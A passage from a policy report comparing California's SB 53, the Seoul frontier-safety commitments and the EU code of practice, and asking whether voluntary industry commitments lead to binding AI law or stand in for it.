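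| SB 53, January 2026 | Yes | A list of contents, with thresholds chosen by each company | California's attorney general |

SB 53 made the framework binding and enforceable, but it is no more precise than the Seoul text about how much risk is too much. It also omits the strongest promise in that text, to hold back a model whose risks the company can't control. The EU code includes a version of that promise, though the company makes the first judgement about whether the risk is acceptable.

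### Do soft tools lead to law or replace it?

Soft tools can lead to law because legislators rarely know how to test a frontier model, so they borrow methods that companies have already tried, as they did with the safety framework. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, convened a group of academics and other experts who recommended "trust but verify", and Anthropic said that SB 53 put this principle into practice by requiring disclosure instead of prescribing technical measures, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

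California also supports the opposite view, that a promise or an expert report lets a government appear to act while it puts off a law. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety testing and independent audits on large developers. Newsom vetoed it and set up the expert group instead. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a weaker law that drew on the group's ideas but did not require the audits. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, predicted that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

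In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for the largest models instead of binding duties. The European Parliament resisted, and negotiators agreed on legal duties with a code to explain them. Companies got much of the flexibility they wanted, but the European Commission can still fine those that do too little to meet those duties.

The White House accord of September 2026 had little binding regulation to replace in Washington, because Trump had opposed strict rules long before it and no federal law on frontier models was close to passing. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the companies as endorsing self-regulation over government oversight while Newsom was deciding which state bills to sign, but the accord did not stop California from acting. Newsom signed a law on automated decisions about workers the day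 after the accord, and in November the state recommended safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

When a bill is close to becoming law, as in California in 2024, a voluntary alternative can give a hesitant governor a reason to reject it. A voluntary practice can also give legislators something to copy if there is no bill yet. Türk's letter probably did not displace any law, because the American government was not preparing one, but its requests to companies were too general for legislators to copy. His office's June report, with its proposals on audits, would be more useful to someone drafting a bill.
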